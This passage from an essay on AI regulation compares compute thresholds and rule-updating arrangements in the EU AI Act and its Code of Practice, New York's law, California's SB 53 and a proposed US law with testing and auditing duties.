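The EU's AI Act shows why it matters both who may change the rules and what the law fixes. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed that its duties would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies, but they cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass the threshold within a few years. New York's threshold is 10²⁶ operations, but if the computation used in training triples each year, a threshold ten times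 as high stays useful for only about two years longer. Updating the threshold would not help if developers found ways to make dangerous models with less computation.

The chairs of that group wanted the Code reviewed regularly, for instance every two years, so that companies could plan ahead. They would allow emergency changes with immediate effect only in very rare cases. California's legislators, by contrast, dropped a proposal to let the attorney general adjust the definitions in SB 53.

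The US legislation that Amodei has proposed would set a speed limit, require testing and auditing, and place evaluators inside companies. Companies would then no longer control some of the most important rules. Lawmakers would have to decide who could change the speed limit once its measure of progress stopped working, and whether the companies it covers would have any say.
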